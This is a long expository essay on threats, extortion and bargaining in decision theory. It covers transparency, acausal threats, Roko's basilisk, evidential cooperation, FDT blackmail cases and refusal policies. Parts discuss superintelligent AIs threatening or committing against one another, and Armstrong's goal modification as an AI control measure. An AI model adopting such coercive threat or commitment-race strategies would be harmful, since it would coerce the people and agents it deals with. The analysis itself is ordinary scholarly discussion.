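If Alice's button instead destroyed $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, each might refuse to pay, hoping the others would pay enough to satisfy her. Paying would also be risky, because she might press the button anyway if the others refused. She could therefore carry out a threat that the ten would together have paid to avoid. But if they could agree to retaliate together, she would have little to gain from threatening any one of them.

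### What transparency would change

Suppose the threatener in the illustration could see how much the target would lose from the harm. She would demand slightly less than that, and he would always give in.

| | Harm known only to the target | Harm known to both |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she executes the threat | 45% | 0% |
| Threatener's average gain | 20.25 | 50 |
| Target's average loss | 34.88 | 50 |
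| Average value destroyed | 14.63 | 0 |

Transparency would prevent every threat from being carried out, but it would leave the target worse off. He therefore has good reason to keep his secret, even at the risk that the threat is carried out.

The target might do better if he could choose whether to prove what he would lose. Targets who would lose less than 45 could prove how much they would lose and pay about that amount. The threatener could still demand 45 from the others, who would all pay, so she would never carry out her threat. Targets would lose no more on average than under secrecy, and the threatener would gain everything saved by not carrying out threats. But she might instead assume that anyone who offers no proof would lose 100, and demand 100 from him. Targets would then gain nothing by staying silent, and if they all offered proof, their average loss would be 50.

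*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a general version of this problem, in which a party that learns the other's private information can take all of the other's gains from a deal. Its results suggest that the party with the private information does not benefit from being able to commit in advance to what it will reveal. However, in some equilibria that party does worse than if it could not prove anything.

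A well-meaning helper can cause similar trouble. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an AI that knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it to a potential attacker. The AI will reveal that a defender is strong to prevent an attack, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the defender is weak. The AI could avoid this by committing in advance to stay silent in both cases. Unless it does, the defender can end up worse off than with no help.

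Proof may also reveal more than the target intended. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which one country offers to split some territory with another, whose army may be strong or weak. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers less than a country with a strong army would accept, and such a country goes to war. Letting inspectors in would prove the army's strength but also reveal its weak point, which the first country could then attack. A country with a strong army therefore keeps the inspectors out, and war follows.

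DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each country uses a device that reveals the country's secrets only if the other country's device will reveal that country's secrets and act as agreed. They prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get while the others punished it without revealing their secrets to it. Some of these outcomes are efficient, so the two countries could avoid war. But the theorem does not determine which outcome agents will choose. Some outcomes may be very one-sided, and agents could still race to commit to the ones they prefer.

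Computer programs that can read each other's code are the extreme case. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that each program can cooperate on the condition that it can verify the other will too. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this can produce cooperation even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player would otherwise do better by defecting. One program that achieves this cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

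Extortion has no obvious solution. Baumann notes that if both sides can simulate each other perfectly, a threatener might see that the target will never pay and give up, but the target might just as plausibly see that the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat, and pay. No threat is carried out in either case, but the target is much worse off in the second. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a 2023 result by Kovarik and colleagues that letting agents simulate one another can build trust but can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

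Clifton sees a similar conflict in commitment races. A country that watches its rival closely may notice the rival building a doomsday device in time to avoid making an incompatible commitment. But the rival has more reason to build the device if it knows that someone is watching, just as a driver in a game of chicken has little reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it.

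Being easy to predict can even be an advantage. Baumann mentions an argument that if only one side can predict the other, the predictable side benefits because the other side can verify its commitments. On this view, a person facing an AI that predicts people perfectly could decide never to give in, and the AI would know that threats were useless. But this works only if the person could keep to that decision under pressure, because the AI would also know if they couldn't.

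## Whether threats can work between agents who never meet

Suppose Alice and Bob live so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Alice can still do things Bob hates. If he cares about suffering wherever it happens, she can create suffering animals in her region. Bob can also do things Alice wants, such as building shrines to her in his region if she wants them to exist anywhere in the universe. But neither can make or answer a demand except by working out how the other thinks.

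### What a distant threat needs

An acausal threat has to meet four conditions. Alice must be able to predict whether Bob would give in. Bob must be able to work out what Alice wants and what she will do if he refuses. Each one's choice must depend on the other's. Finally, Alice must be willing to spend resources on carrying out the harm even though Bob will never observe it.

Alice has never observed Bob, so she would have to predict him from general knowledge of physics, evolution and how minds work. A superintelligence might be able to estimate what share of civilizations like Bob's would comply. Predicting a single Bob is harder, because his decision could depend on details of his life that she cannot learn. If she instead does harm whenever too few Bobs comply, one Bob's refusal matters only as evidence of what the others do.

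Bob's task is even harder if he is human. He would have to pick Alice out from a vast number of possible agents and figure out what she wants without any message from her. He cannot know what to concede if he has only a vague fear that someone might punish him. If he never thinks about distant threateners, Alice cannot influence him by threatening, so she has no reason to try.

Even if Bob imagines the threat vividly, Alice gains nothing by carrying it out unless what he imagines depends on what she would really do. Suppose his shrines are worth 10 units to her and she loses 1 unit by doing the harm. If there is a 20% chance that he builds them even when she would never do the harm, her expected gain is 2. If she would do the harm whenever he doesn't build, and the chance that he builds is still 20%, her expected gain is only 20% × 10 − 80% × 1, or 1.2. Her willingness to do the harm benefits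 her only if it raises the chance that he builds above about 27%. This threshold is lower if she loses less by doing the harm, but it always stays above 20%.

Stories about acausal trade often explain this dependence through simulation: one civilization simulates another, which is simulating the first, and so on without end. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, argues that civilizations could reason about each other much more efficiently by writing out arguments or proofs. He points to a result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that two civilizations both keep some norm. Suppose they will keep it whenever they can prove that a proof of x would make x true. The lemma shows that they will then keep it:

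1. If x is true, then it is trivially true that a proof of x would make x true.
2. So a proof of x would yield a proof of that conditional statement.
3. By the civilizations' rule, a proof of the conditional statement makes x true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together prove the conditional statement, so the rule applies and x is true.

The method requires no simulation, and the reasoning stops after a few lines. However, a reviewer of Critch's essay doubts that such proofs are the right model of acausal trade, because searching for proofs is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the method far beyond toy versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The method also seems to suit traders better than threateners. Two traders each have a reason to adopt a rule that lets them prove they will cooperate, but Bob has no similar reason to adopt a rule that lets Alice prove he will give in.

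The last condition is hard for Alice to meet because doing the harm cannot even earn her a reputation among distant targets, who will never learn of it. She would have to follow through because of a policy chosen in advance, and Bob would have to know her well enough to tell that policy from a bluff. A human could hardly know a superintelligence that well. Two superintelligences might come closer to meeting all four conditions, so the case against acausal threats is weaker for them.

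The best-known alleged example is Roko's basilisk, named after the user who proposed it on the forum LessWrong in 2010. He imagined that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them. The prospect of this punishment was supposed to make people help now. Most people who have examined the argument reject it. Once the AI existed, punishing anyone would use up resources and could not make it exist any sooner. The people it was meant to frighten cannot predict it in enough detail to tell whether it would follow through, and those who ignore the idea give it no reason to punish them. Other possible AIs might also punish people for helping. The idea has nevertheless caused distress. Critch has heard from several people that thinking about acausal trade harmed the mental health of someone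 they knew. He blames dwelling on worst-case trades, and believes careful reasoning shows that knowing about the subject poses no powerful danger.

### Correlation without punishment

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires much less, because it relies on correlation instead of a conditional deal. I don't have to predict a particular agent, check that it kept its side of a deal, or punish it if it didn't. If I decide not to cooperate, I merely have less reason to expect help from agents who think as I do. According to a comment on *Acausal normalcy*, people who try to exploit ECL automatically drop out of the set of cooperators. They lose others' help without anyone having to harm them.

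A threatener benefits from knowing more about its target, whereas ECL can break down if agents know too much. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of answers to common objections, raise the possibility that distant superintelligences already know everything we do. They would then see our actions as fixed and learn nothing new about us from their own choices. A commenter on the list suggests that commitment races don't make much sense for ECL on its own. In a race, each agent hopes the other will adapt to its commitment, but an agent that rushes to commit should expect agents who think like it to rush as well.

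ECL and acausal trade may differ only in degree. Another commenter quotes a passage in which Oesterheld treats superrationality as a special case of acausal trade, where agents already know enough to establish that their decisions are correlated and so don't need detailed models of each other. The commenter thinks ECL still involves complicated circular reasoning. If two agents are alike except that only one takes their likeness into account, their choices may no longer match, so an agent has to check that the correlation still holds once it reasons about it.

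Writers on ECL have paid little attention to threats. None of the headings in Oesterheld's long 2017 paper mentions them. Nguyen and Aldred don't discuss them, apart from a footnote naming XOR Blackmail, a thought experiment that some philosophers use to argue against evidential decision theory.

### Would a threatener expect to be threatened?

In his introduction, Oesterheld argues that if we give up opportunities to exploit other value systems, similar agents elsewhere are more likely to do the same. This suggests an argument against making threats, because if similar agents decide alike, choosing to threaten others is evidence that others will threaten you.

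Whether the argument succeeds depends on what the agent stands to gain and lose. Suppose there are 100 agents, 50 with one set of values and 50 with another, and each can threaten agents of the other kind. On average, a threat produces a gain of 10 by the threatener's values and a loss of 15 by the target's. If an agent's decision to threaten raises each other agent's chance of threatening by 10 percentage points, it should expect about five more threats from each kind. By its values, the threats from its own kind add 50 and those from the other kind subtract 75, so it should refrain.

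| Agent considering a threat | Expected gain from its own kind's threats | Expected loss from the other kind's threats | Does threatening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally vulnerable and equally correlated with everyone | 50 | 75 | No |
| Loses only 2 from each threat | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Half as correlated with the other kind | 50 | 37.5 | Yes |

An agent that loses little from threats has less reason to refrain from making them. Such agents are easier to imagine when they are far away, because nobody can reach their property. Others can harm a distant agent only by doing something it dislikes in their own region. Bob is vulnerable because he hates suffering, which anyone can create. An agent that wants only paperclips may not hate anything that others could create. A distant threatener could only refuse to make paperclips, unless its region already contained some that it could destroy.

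The reviewer of Critch's essay raises a similar objection to the idea that agents will be kind so that others will be kind to them. Agents with less to fear from others will find this reason less persuasive. It is also unclear which agents count as "others". Humans may not be advanced enough for distant civilizations to take into account, or their treatment of animals may already have marked them as agents others need not treat well.

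Similarity may not be mutual, either. Nguyen and Aldred describe a case in which one agent's choice is evidence about a second agent's, the second's is evidence about a third's, and the third's is evidence about the first's. If none of the agents who can threaten Alice decides as she does, her threats are not evidence about theirs.

An agent that has nothing to fear may still have reasons not to threaten others. It may want their help, and threatening them would give it evidence that they won't provide it. Nguyen and Aldred report a rough estimate by Oesterheld that acting on ECL is worth as much to his values as multiplying his resources, and those of closely correlated agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. A threatener with similar prospects would have a lot to lose. An updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, might also refrain if it chose that policy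 before taking into account how vulnerable it was. Nguyen and Aldred think updatelessness arguably makes many interactions more symmetrical. But an agent that was sure of its advantage when it chose its policy would not have this reason to refrain.

### Which disagreement point?

Even if nobody makes a threat, the power to harm could affect which compromise agents settle on. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats ECL as a bargaining problem. Distant agents must choose among many possible compromises without bargaining, and a well-supported bargaining rule might make one stand out. He suggests Nash's solution, but that requires a disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails, and it is unclear what that would be when no bargaining takes place.

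A natural disagreement point is the outcome when all agents serve only their own values. The alternative is the threat point, where each agent carries out the threat it would choose in Nash's later theory. The table below adapts an example of Treutlein's that shows how much the choice can matter, replacing his two players with Alice and Bob, who are far apart.

| | Alice helps Bob's values | Alice serves only her own | Alice harms Bob's values |
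|---|---|---|---|
| Bob helps Alice's values | Bob 4, Alice 4 | Bob 2, Alice 5 | Bob −4, Alice 2 |
| Bob serves only his own | Bob 5, Alice 2 | Bob 3, Alice 3 | Bob −3, Alice 2 |

If Alice and Bob each serve only their own values, each gets 3. Starting from there, Nash's bargaining solution is for both to help each other, so that each gets 4. But Alice can also harm what Bob cares about, which costs her 1 and him 6. This threat moves the starting point to 2 for Alice and −3 for Bob, and from there Nash's solution gives Alice 4.75 and Bob 2.5. They get these payoffs on average if Bob always helps and Alice helps only a quarter of the time. Bob then gets less than the 3 he would have had if neither had tried to cooperate.

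Correlated reasoning does not by itself rule this out. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about everyone's choices under which each agent expects at least as much given that it does its part as it would given that it did anything else. He proves that the agreement based on the threat point can be a dependency equilibrium. Bob could rationally accept 2.5 if he believed that agents like Alice do harm wherever agents like him refuse, but the proof does not show that he should believe this. The agreement that gives both of them 4 is also a dependency equilibrium, as is anything else that both prefer to the outcome where each gets 3.

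Treutlein doubts that the threat point is the right choice. Using it means assuming that agents can commit to actions that would not otherwise be in their interest, and he thinks rational agents can reasonably refuse to give in to coercion. He thinks threats plausibly matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, since nobody makes an explicit threat. But he leaves the question open, because threats might be relevant to ECL for the same reasons that bargaining theory is.

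Distant agents could also disagree about what "serving only one's own values" involves. In an example from Nguyen and Aldred, another agent has $1 and three options. It can pay the dollar so that we get $10, keep it and give us $1 at no cost to itself, or keep it and give us nothing. We might assume that it would give us the free dollar by default, while it might assume that the default is to give us nothing. We would then count getting nothing as a loss, and the other agent would not. People have the same difficulty telling threats from offers, but distant agents cannot discuss it.

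Nguyen and Aldred hope that agents can avoid such problems by making the same abstract commitment, to do their best for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. They also mention an unpublished argument that differences between agents' options make ECL irrelevant. One commenter questions whether a person can make such a commitment just by sincerely intending to keep it. When the person later has to sacrifice something, their decision may be evidence only about agents in similar situations, not about those who were once considering the same commitment.

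### Side deals that leave others out

An agreement among many agents can also fail because some of them would do better by making a separate deal. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 3 each if they don't cooperate. The first two can get 5 each by helping each other. The third has a lot to gain from their help but can do little in return. The Nash bargaining solution gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the first two would rather cooperate only with each other.

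In his next example, which is worse for the agent left out, the third agent benefits from what the first two do for themselves. Without cooperation, the first two get 5 each and the third gets 15. If the first two pursue a shared goal, they get 8 each, but the third gets only 5. An agreement giving them 6, 6 and 17 would be better for everyone than no cooperation, but the first two would abandon it for their own deal. No stable agreement gives the third agent the 15 it would get without cooperation.

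The third agent loses 10 although nobody has threatened it. By Elhauge's test, the others' plan is not a contrived threat, because they would carry it out even if they could demand nothing in return. A disagreement point that ignores such side deals assigns the third agent more than it can keep, while one that includes threats assigns it too little.

Agents could also use threats to prevent side deals. A common definition of stability assumes that if a group breaks away, everyone else responds in whatever way is worst for it. This makes more agreements stable, because groups stay in for fear of reprisals. Treutlein considers such threats undesirable and shows that stability does not require them if each agent's total value is the sum of what every agent contributes to it. Some stable agreement then always exists, even if outsiders respond to a breakaway group only by making efficient deals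 among themselves. He suggests basing the disagreement point on the same assumption about outsiders, so that each agent's fallback is the best it could do if the others made whichever of these deals was worst for it. In his second example, this gives the third agent a fallback of 5 instead of 15.

His assumption about value holds for people who want the largest total of wellbeing in the universe, but not for those who want the highest average.

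### What a very large population changes

If the universe is large enough, it may contain every kind of threatener, including some who would punish Bob for building shrines and others who would punish him for not building them. Knowing that a threatener exists therefore gives him little guidance, and he needs to know how common each kind is.

Treutlein's model shows that the same is true of cooperation. In a very large population, an agent can ignore what happens in its own region, because almost everything it cares about happens elsewhere. A compromise then benefits a given kind of agent if

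(share of other kinds × what each of them adds) > (share of its own kind × what each of them gives up).

The shares are what the agent believes about everyone else, and the total number of agents cancels out. In one version of the model, there are two kinds of agent, and value grows with the square root of the resources devoted to it. If each kind believes that half of all other agents are of the other kind, the best even-handed deal improves on no deal by about 41%. The improvement falls to about 5% if each believes the share is a quarter, and to about 1% if it is an eighth. Gains shrink quickly because each kind gives less to agents it considers rare and also expects less from them. The gains shrink more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources.

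Threats scale in a similar way. Imagine a thousand threateners and a million targets who all hate the same thing. If each threatener could do 5,000 units of harm, as measured by the targets' shared values, the total at stake is 5 million units, or 5 per target. In a universe a thousand times larger with the same proportions, it is still 5 per target. A larger population doesn't by itself make threats more profitable, but it does make their results more predictable. If each target independently has a one in a thousand chance of giving in, about a million in a billion will. A threatener who dislikes gambling might therefore be more willing to threaten a large population, as long as what those million concede is worth more to her than what she would give up to do the harm.

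Opposed demands can cancel out. Suppose three agents in every million would do a certain amount of harm if Bob built no shrines, and two in every million would do the same amount if he built some. Building shrines would then reduce the total harm by only the amount that one agent in every million would do. If the two groups were equally common, building shrines would make no difference to the total. Bob also has no reason to build if he has no idea which group is larger and treats the two possibilities as equally likely.

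But even if opposing demands cancel out, Bob suffers from one group or the other whatever he does if the threateners carry out their threats. This harm might still be avoided, because an agent who foresees that the demands will cancel has no reason to threaten him in the first place. The demands might not cancel exactly, though. Many agents with different goals might demand the same thing, such as more resources for some widely shared purpose, and few might have any reason to oppose it. A superintelligence that could estimate what share of agents is on each side would have less protection from cancellation than a person who cannot.

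### Declining to deal

An agent might instead be built to ignore acausal dealings altogether. Armstrong (2015) proposes a way to do this in *Acausal trade barriers*, as part of a search for ways to control AI systems. He considers two distant AIs that reason identically: Clippy, which values only paperclips, and Stapley, which values only staples. Each can make either one item that it values or ten that the other values. Since both will make the same choice, they cooperate, and each gets ten items it values instead of one.

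Armstrong then changes their goals. Clippy is almost certain to be switched on, but there is a tiny chance that it won't be. Its new goal is the number of paperclips minus the number that would be expected if it had never been switched on:

new value = paperclips − expected paperclips if Clippy is never switched on.

If both cooperate, Stapley makes ten paperclips. It would have made them even if Clippy had stayed off, because it can't tell whether Clippy is on. The ten paperclips therefore cancel out, and Clippy scores about 0. If both refuse to cooperate, Clippy makes one paperclip that would not otherwise exist, so it scores 1. Changing Stapley's goal in the same way has the same effect, so they stop trading.

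Armstrong's post is about trade, but the method should also block threats. Suppose a distant agent will destroy ten paperclips in its own region if it predicts that Clippy would refuse to make staples. Under its original goal, Clippy gives in, because giving in is worth 0 and refusing is worth 1 − 10 = −9. Under the new goal, the lost paperclips cancel out because the distant agent would have destroyed them even if Clippy had stayed off. Refusing is now worth 1, so Clippy refuses.

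With this protection, Clippy also gives up the cooperation that was worth 10 under its original goal. Armstrong suggests in the discussion that it might be possible to permit some acausal trades and block others, but he doesn't explain how. Commenters ask what happens if other agents can check whether Clippy exists, or don't know that its goal has changed. A threatener who doesn't know about the change might still carry out the threat. Clippy would no longer care, but anyone who shared its original goal would lose ten paperclips. Another commenter worries that Clippy might replace other agents with extensions of itself, so that their paperclips would count as its own work.

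### Norms that distant civilizations might share

Critch thinks discussions of acausal trade focus too much on deals between two parties. In his view, a civilization would do better to produce things that many others value, since it could then expect rewards from all of them. It could also help decide which norms this wider "acausal society" adopts, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade. He calls the result acausal normalcy, because what is common among civilizations and what they accept as right would tend to reinforce each other.

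The norms he considers most likely concern boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means approaching it only in ways that those on the other side consent to. He thinks such a norm could gain wide support because living things need boundaries to exist. One of his examples is a rule that distant civilizations should get our consent before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. He also expects acausal considerations to favour familiar values such as nonviolence, honesty and mercy.

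Norms like these would discourage many threats, but Alice doesn't cross any of Bob's boundaries by creating suffering in her own region. A norm against threats would therefore have to cover what agents do in their own regions.

The reviewer of Critch's essay agrees that it helps to think about the acausal economy as a whole, but doubts that its norms would resemble human morality so closely. Human moral philosophy probably reflects biases specific to our species and to life on Earth. Most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we don't know, and we would be unaware of the norm against them. The reviewer adds that Critch has offered little compelling mathematics for his claims about boundaries.

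The norms would also be difficult to enforce. Civilizations could withhold cooperation from those they expect to make threats, but that would do little to deter a threatener who wanted nothing from them. Critch himself notes that norms are not laws of physics and that people often break theirs. He strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey acausal norms, so he doesn't see these norms as a solution to AI safety.

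### If agents correlate mainly with their own kind

DiGiovanni's doubt about ECL is that agents may correlate mainly with those who share their values. He applies this doubt to humans and early AI systems, and thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too. In a later note, he writes that the argument "basically holds up", though he doesn't consider it especially important.

Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023) explains why correlation might be so limited. One agent's choice is evidence about another's only if they share a decision theory, process information in similar ways, and have seen similar evidence. People hardly meet this standard even with themselves, since someone who hears the same argument on two different days might reach different conclusions because of their mood or who was speaking. An agent who met it from a completely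 different starting point would be a rare coincidence, like unrelated species evolving to look and behave the same. Buhler concludes that the agents correlated with us either roughly share our values or have values we can't predict, and that trying to help the second group would probably waste our effort. He warns that he stated his views more strongly than he held them, and considers DiGiovanni's version of the argument better.

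A larger population doesn't compensate for correlating mainly with agents who share one's own values. Buhler raises the possible reply that even if only a tiny share of the agents correlated with us have different values, there might be enough of them to make cooperation worthwhile. But in Treutlein's formula, the losses grow with the population as fast as the gains do, because when I give something up to help other values, that is evidence that everyone who shares my values does too.

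This doubt also weakens the argument that threatening others is evidence of being threatened. In the third row of the earlier table, an agent only half as correlated with the other kind gains by making threats. If Alice correlates only with agents who share her values, her decision to threaten Bob is evidence that they are threatening agents like him too, which she welcomes, but it is not evidence about whether anyone will threaten her. For her threat to work, Alice and Bob would still have to predict each other, and the small influences that Buhler describes make this difficult. If they could do so anyway, concern about being threatened would not deter her, and whether she gained anything would depend on how she expected Bob to respond.

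## Policies of refusing to pay

Once Alice has committed to pressing her button if Bob doesn't pay, he is better off paying. But people known to pay receive more threats, and decision theorists disagree about whether this gives Bob any reason to refuse after Alice has made her demand.

### One letter, three decision theories

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) compares three decision theories on a case called the Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that, once started, sends the target a letter and then publishes the information unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1 million, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and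 her predictions are always right.

The program is already running, so paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1 million. A causal agent, which considers only what its choice causes, therefore pays. An evidential agent makes the choice that it would consider the best news to learn it had made. It already knows from the letter that the program is running, so paying is still the better news, and it pays too. Before any letter arrived, both agents would have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

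Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent regards its choice as the output of a decision procedure. The blackmailer has modelled the same procedure to predict the choice, so the agent asks which output would lead to the best result, given that her prediction would match it. If the output is "pay", she sends the letter and the agent loses $1,000, whereas if it is "refuse", she never starts the program. The functional agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter. An updateless agent also refuses, because it would have chosen that policy before any letter came.

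A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends the letter to an agent who would refuse, so Yudkowsky and Soares also consider one who wrongly expects 0.09% of refusers to pay. Refusing is still slightly better on average, because a refuser has a 0.09% chance of losing $1 million, an average loss of $900, while a payer always loses $1,000. The two policies break even at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that the functional agent pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which it would pay, apparently a slip for 0.11%.) Refusal makes sense only if the error rate is below the ratio of the demand to the harm, so small demands backed by terrible threats are the hardest to refuse.

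Evidential agents act differently from causal ones in another case, which Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from a similar one about a share-trading AI in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1 million of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and writes to her only if either the house is sound and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay.

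| | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Functional agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Termite letter | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

Once the letter has arrived, paying would prove that the house is sound, so the evidential agent pays. But paying has no effect on termites. People who would pay have infested houses just as often as people who wouldn't, and they also lose $1,000 whenever the letter comes. The predictor makes no threat in the usual sense, but the case shows that someone can extract money from evidential agents just by arranging for payment to be good news.

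Refusing is the better policy in the Mechanical Blackmail because the blackmailer adapts to the target, predicting whether he will pay before she decides whether to start the program. If she had instead committed to threatening everyone, and he could predict that, refusing would not prevent the threat. Functional decision theory doesn't settle which side adapts to the other, and Baumann found no obvious answer even for agents who can simulate each other perfectly.

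### The refuser who is threatened anyway

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. His *On Functional Decision Theory* considers someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting who will pay. The target is sure never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane, even though people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, because this person is already being blackmailed.

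An agent following functional decision theory would often agree with Schwarz that it should pay the $1. If ruin costs $1 million and every payer gets a demand, refusing is better on average only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. But Schwarz's objection applies to any error rate above zero. If the blackmailer demands $1,000 from each of a million payers and mistakenly threatens 0.09% of a million refusers, the payers lose $1 billion in total. The 900 refusers who are threatened lose $1 million each, or $900 million in total. The refusers do better as a group, but each of those 900 would have been $999,000 better off paying.

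A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that those 900 cases are too rare to decide which theory is better. If the blackmailer is infallible, they never happen, and if she is fallible, refusers still do better on average. A commenter on *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* likewise thinks a simple expected value calculation shows that successful agents don't give in to blackmail. Schwarz grants that selfish functional agents often do better across a population. But he thinks it is fairer to judge a theory by how well it does in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and that causal agents generally do better by that test. He admits he cannot prove that his test is the right one.

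Another reply is that a target reading the letter can't assume he is real. He may be the hypothetical person the blackmailer imagines to make her prediction, and if that person refuses, the real one never gets a letter. Schwarz objects that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The reply would be more persuasive if the blackmailer ran a conscious simulation of the target than if she just knew his character, because the simulated target might have no way to tell that he isn't real.

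Schwarz also objects that the theory is incomplete. A functional agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output that it does not give, and he knows of no good model for reasoning about such impossibilities. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that they lack a general method for working out what depends on a decision procedure. The lack of a method causes little trouble in the Mechanical Blackmail, where the case specifies how the prediction depends on the target's choice, but agents in distant galaxies would have to work out that dependence for themselves.

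The two sides disagree less about which agents to build. Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should give an agent that has to do well over its whole life, and that known refusers are less likely to be blackmailed. But he would change the agent's desires instead of its decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory but has enough pride or vengefulness would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than pay, so blackmailers would leave it alone.

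Refusing out of pride or a desire for revenge has its own drawbacks. In the Mechanical Blackmail case, the target would have to value his pride at more than $999,000 for refusing to be the better choice. Agents who value revenge that highly may also start fights that would not otherwise have happened. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* instead describes an agent that refuses blackmail as gaining a reputation for following a consistent decision theory, with no need for useful irrationality. ("Logical decision theory" covers functional decision theory and its relatives.) *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to make refusal more palatable by describing it as cooperation with one's past self. Someone could then accept Schwarz's view of what is best for the target now and still refuse, much as people keep promises that have become inconvenient.

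### How many payers a threatener needs

Some threateners can't predict individuals and know only how a population tends to behave. Suppose such a threatener picks targets at random, having bound herself to carry out her threat against anyone who refuses. A share q of targets pays her d. The rest refuse, and each refusal costs her c. Her average gain per target is

qd − (1 − q)c,

which is positive only if

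q > c/(c + d).

In the example of Alice's button, d is $1,000 and c is $500, so the threshold is 500/1,500, or one third. This is an illustration, not an estimate of how many people would really pay. The table shows how the threshold changes with other made-up figures.

| Demand (d) | Cost of carrying out the threat (c) | Share of payers needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $500 | 83% |
| $1,000 | $500 | 33% |
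| $5,000 | $500 | 9% |
| $1,000 | $2,500 | 71% |
| $1,000 | $10 | 1% |

A larger demand lowers the threshold, though it may also reduce the number of people who pay. Retaliation raises the threshold because threateners lose more by carrying out their threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes the extreme case, in which threats are pointless because everyone refuses and quickly punishes extortionists. The last row is more worrying because it shows that when inflicting harm takes very few resources, a threatener can profit even if 98% of people refuse.

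Each person who refuses to pay makes threats less profitable, which helps protect everyone else. If 34 of 100 targets would pay, then on the original figures the threatener would collect $34,000 and spend $33,000 carrying out her threat against the other 66. She would gain $1,000, so she makes the threats, and the targets lose $694,000 in total. If one more target refused, she would lose $500 and would do better to threaten nobody.

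But a target can seldom expect its own policy to determine whether threats are profitable. If 60 of the 100 would pay, one who switches to refusing loses $10,000 instead of $1,000, and the threats continue. If only 20 would pay, no threats come, so would-be payers do just as well as refusers. Individual targets then have no selfish reason to keep refusing, even though refusal protects the population, and the number of would-be payers can rise until threats become profitable again.

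Correlated decisions change this calculation. Suppose Bob thinks that many of the other targets will decide as he does. If he pays, he expects that the threats will go ahead and that he will lose $1,000. If he refuses, he loses $10,000 unless enough others refuse too. So refusing is better for him only if it creates a greater than 90% chance that the share of payers falls below a third. If he cares equally about everyone's losses and there are 60 payers, a chance of about 2% is enough, because ending the threats would save the group $460,000, while a solitary refusal would cost it only $9,000.

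Before anyone makes a threat, an evidential agent can treat its own policy of refusing as evidence that threats won't come. Once a threat has arrived, the agent knows that the threatener expected enough targets to pay. Its refusal can then be evidence only that others will face fewer threats, or that it will face fewer later. A functional or updateless agent still takes into account that its policy could have prevented the present threat. A causal agent ignores these considerations and refuses only if others will find out and treat it differently as a result.

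A threatener who can predict individuals doesn't need a third of the population to pay. Suppose only 1% would pay, and she has a test that classifies payers and refusers correctly 95% of the time. Only about 16% of the people it labels as payers would pay, which is too few for her to profit. If the test is right 99% of the time, half of the people it labels as payers would pay, and she profits. The refusers then no longer protect the payers, even though they make up 99% of the population.

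However, accurate prediction also gives each target a selfish reason to refuse. With the 99% test, a refuser has a 1% chance of being threatened and an average loss of $100, while a payer has a 99% chance and an average loss of $990. At these stakes, refusing is better for the individual whenever the test is wrong less than about 9% of the time.

Some threateners ignore incentives. An agent that enjoys doing harm, or that bound itself to make threats before considering how anyone would respond, will threaten a population that refuses to pay as readily as one that pays. Refusing such an agent brings on the harm without deterring any threats. The discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* compares such agents to boulders. A sensible driver swerves to avoid a boulder that fell into the road naturally, but should not swerve for an agent that turned itself into a boulder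 because it expected drivers to swerve. Likewise, a target should not give in because the threatener sent a subordinate with no power to change the terms. To follow this advice, a target has to know why the threatener became so stubborn, which it may be unable to find out.

### When both sides refuse

Refusing can also cause a disaster when neither side means to extort anything, as in Kokotajlo's example of two AGIs with different standards of fairness. Suppose two agents can share 100 if they agree on a division, and otherwise get nothing. One thinks 50 each is fair, and the other thinks it has earned 60. If each treats the other's demand as a threat and never gives in to threats, they end up with nothing, like two drivers in Chicken who both refuse to swerve.

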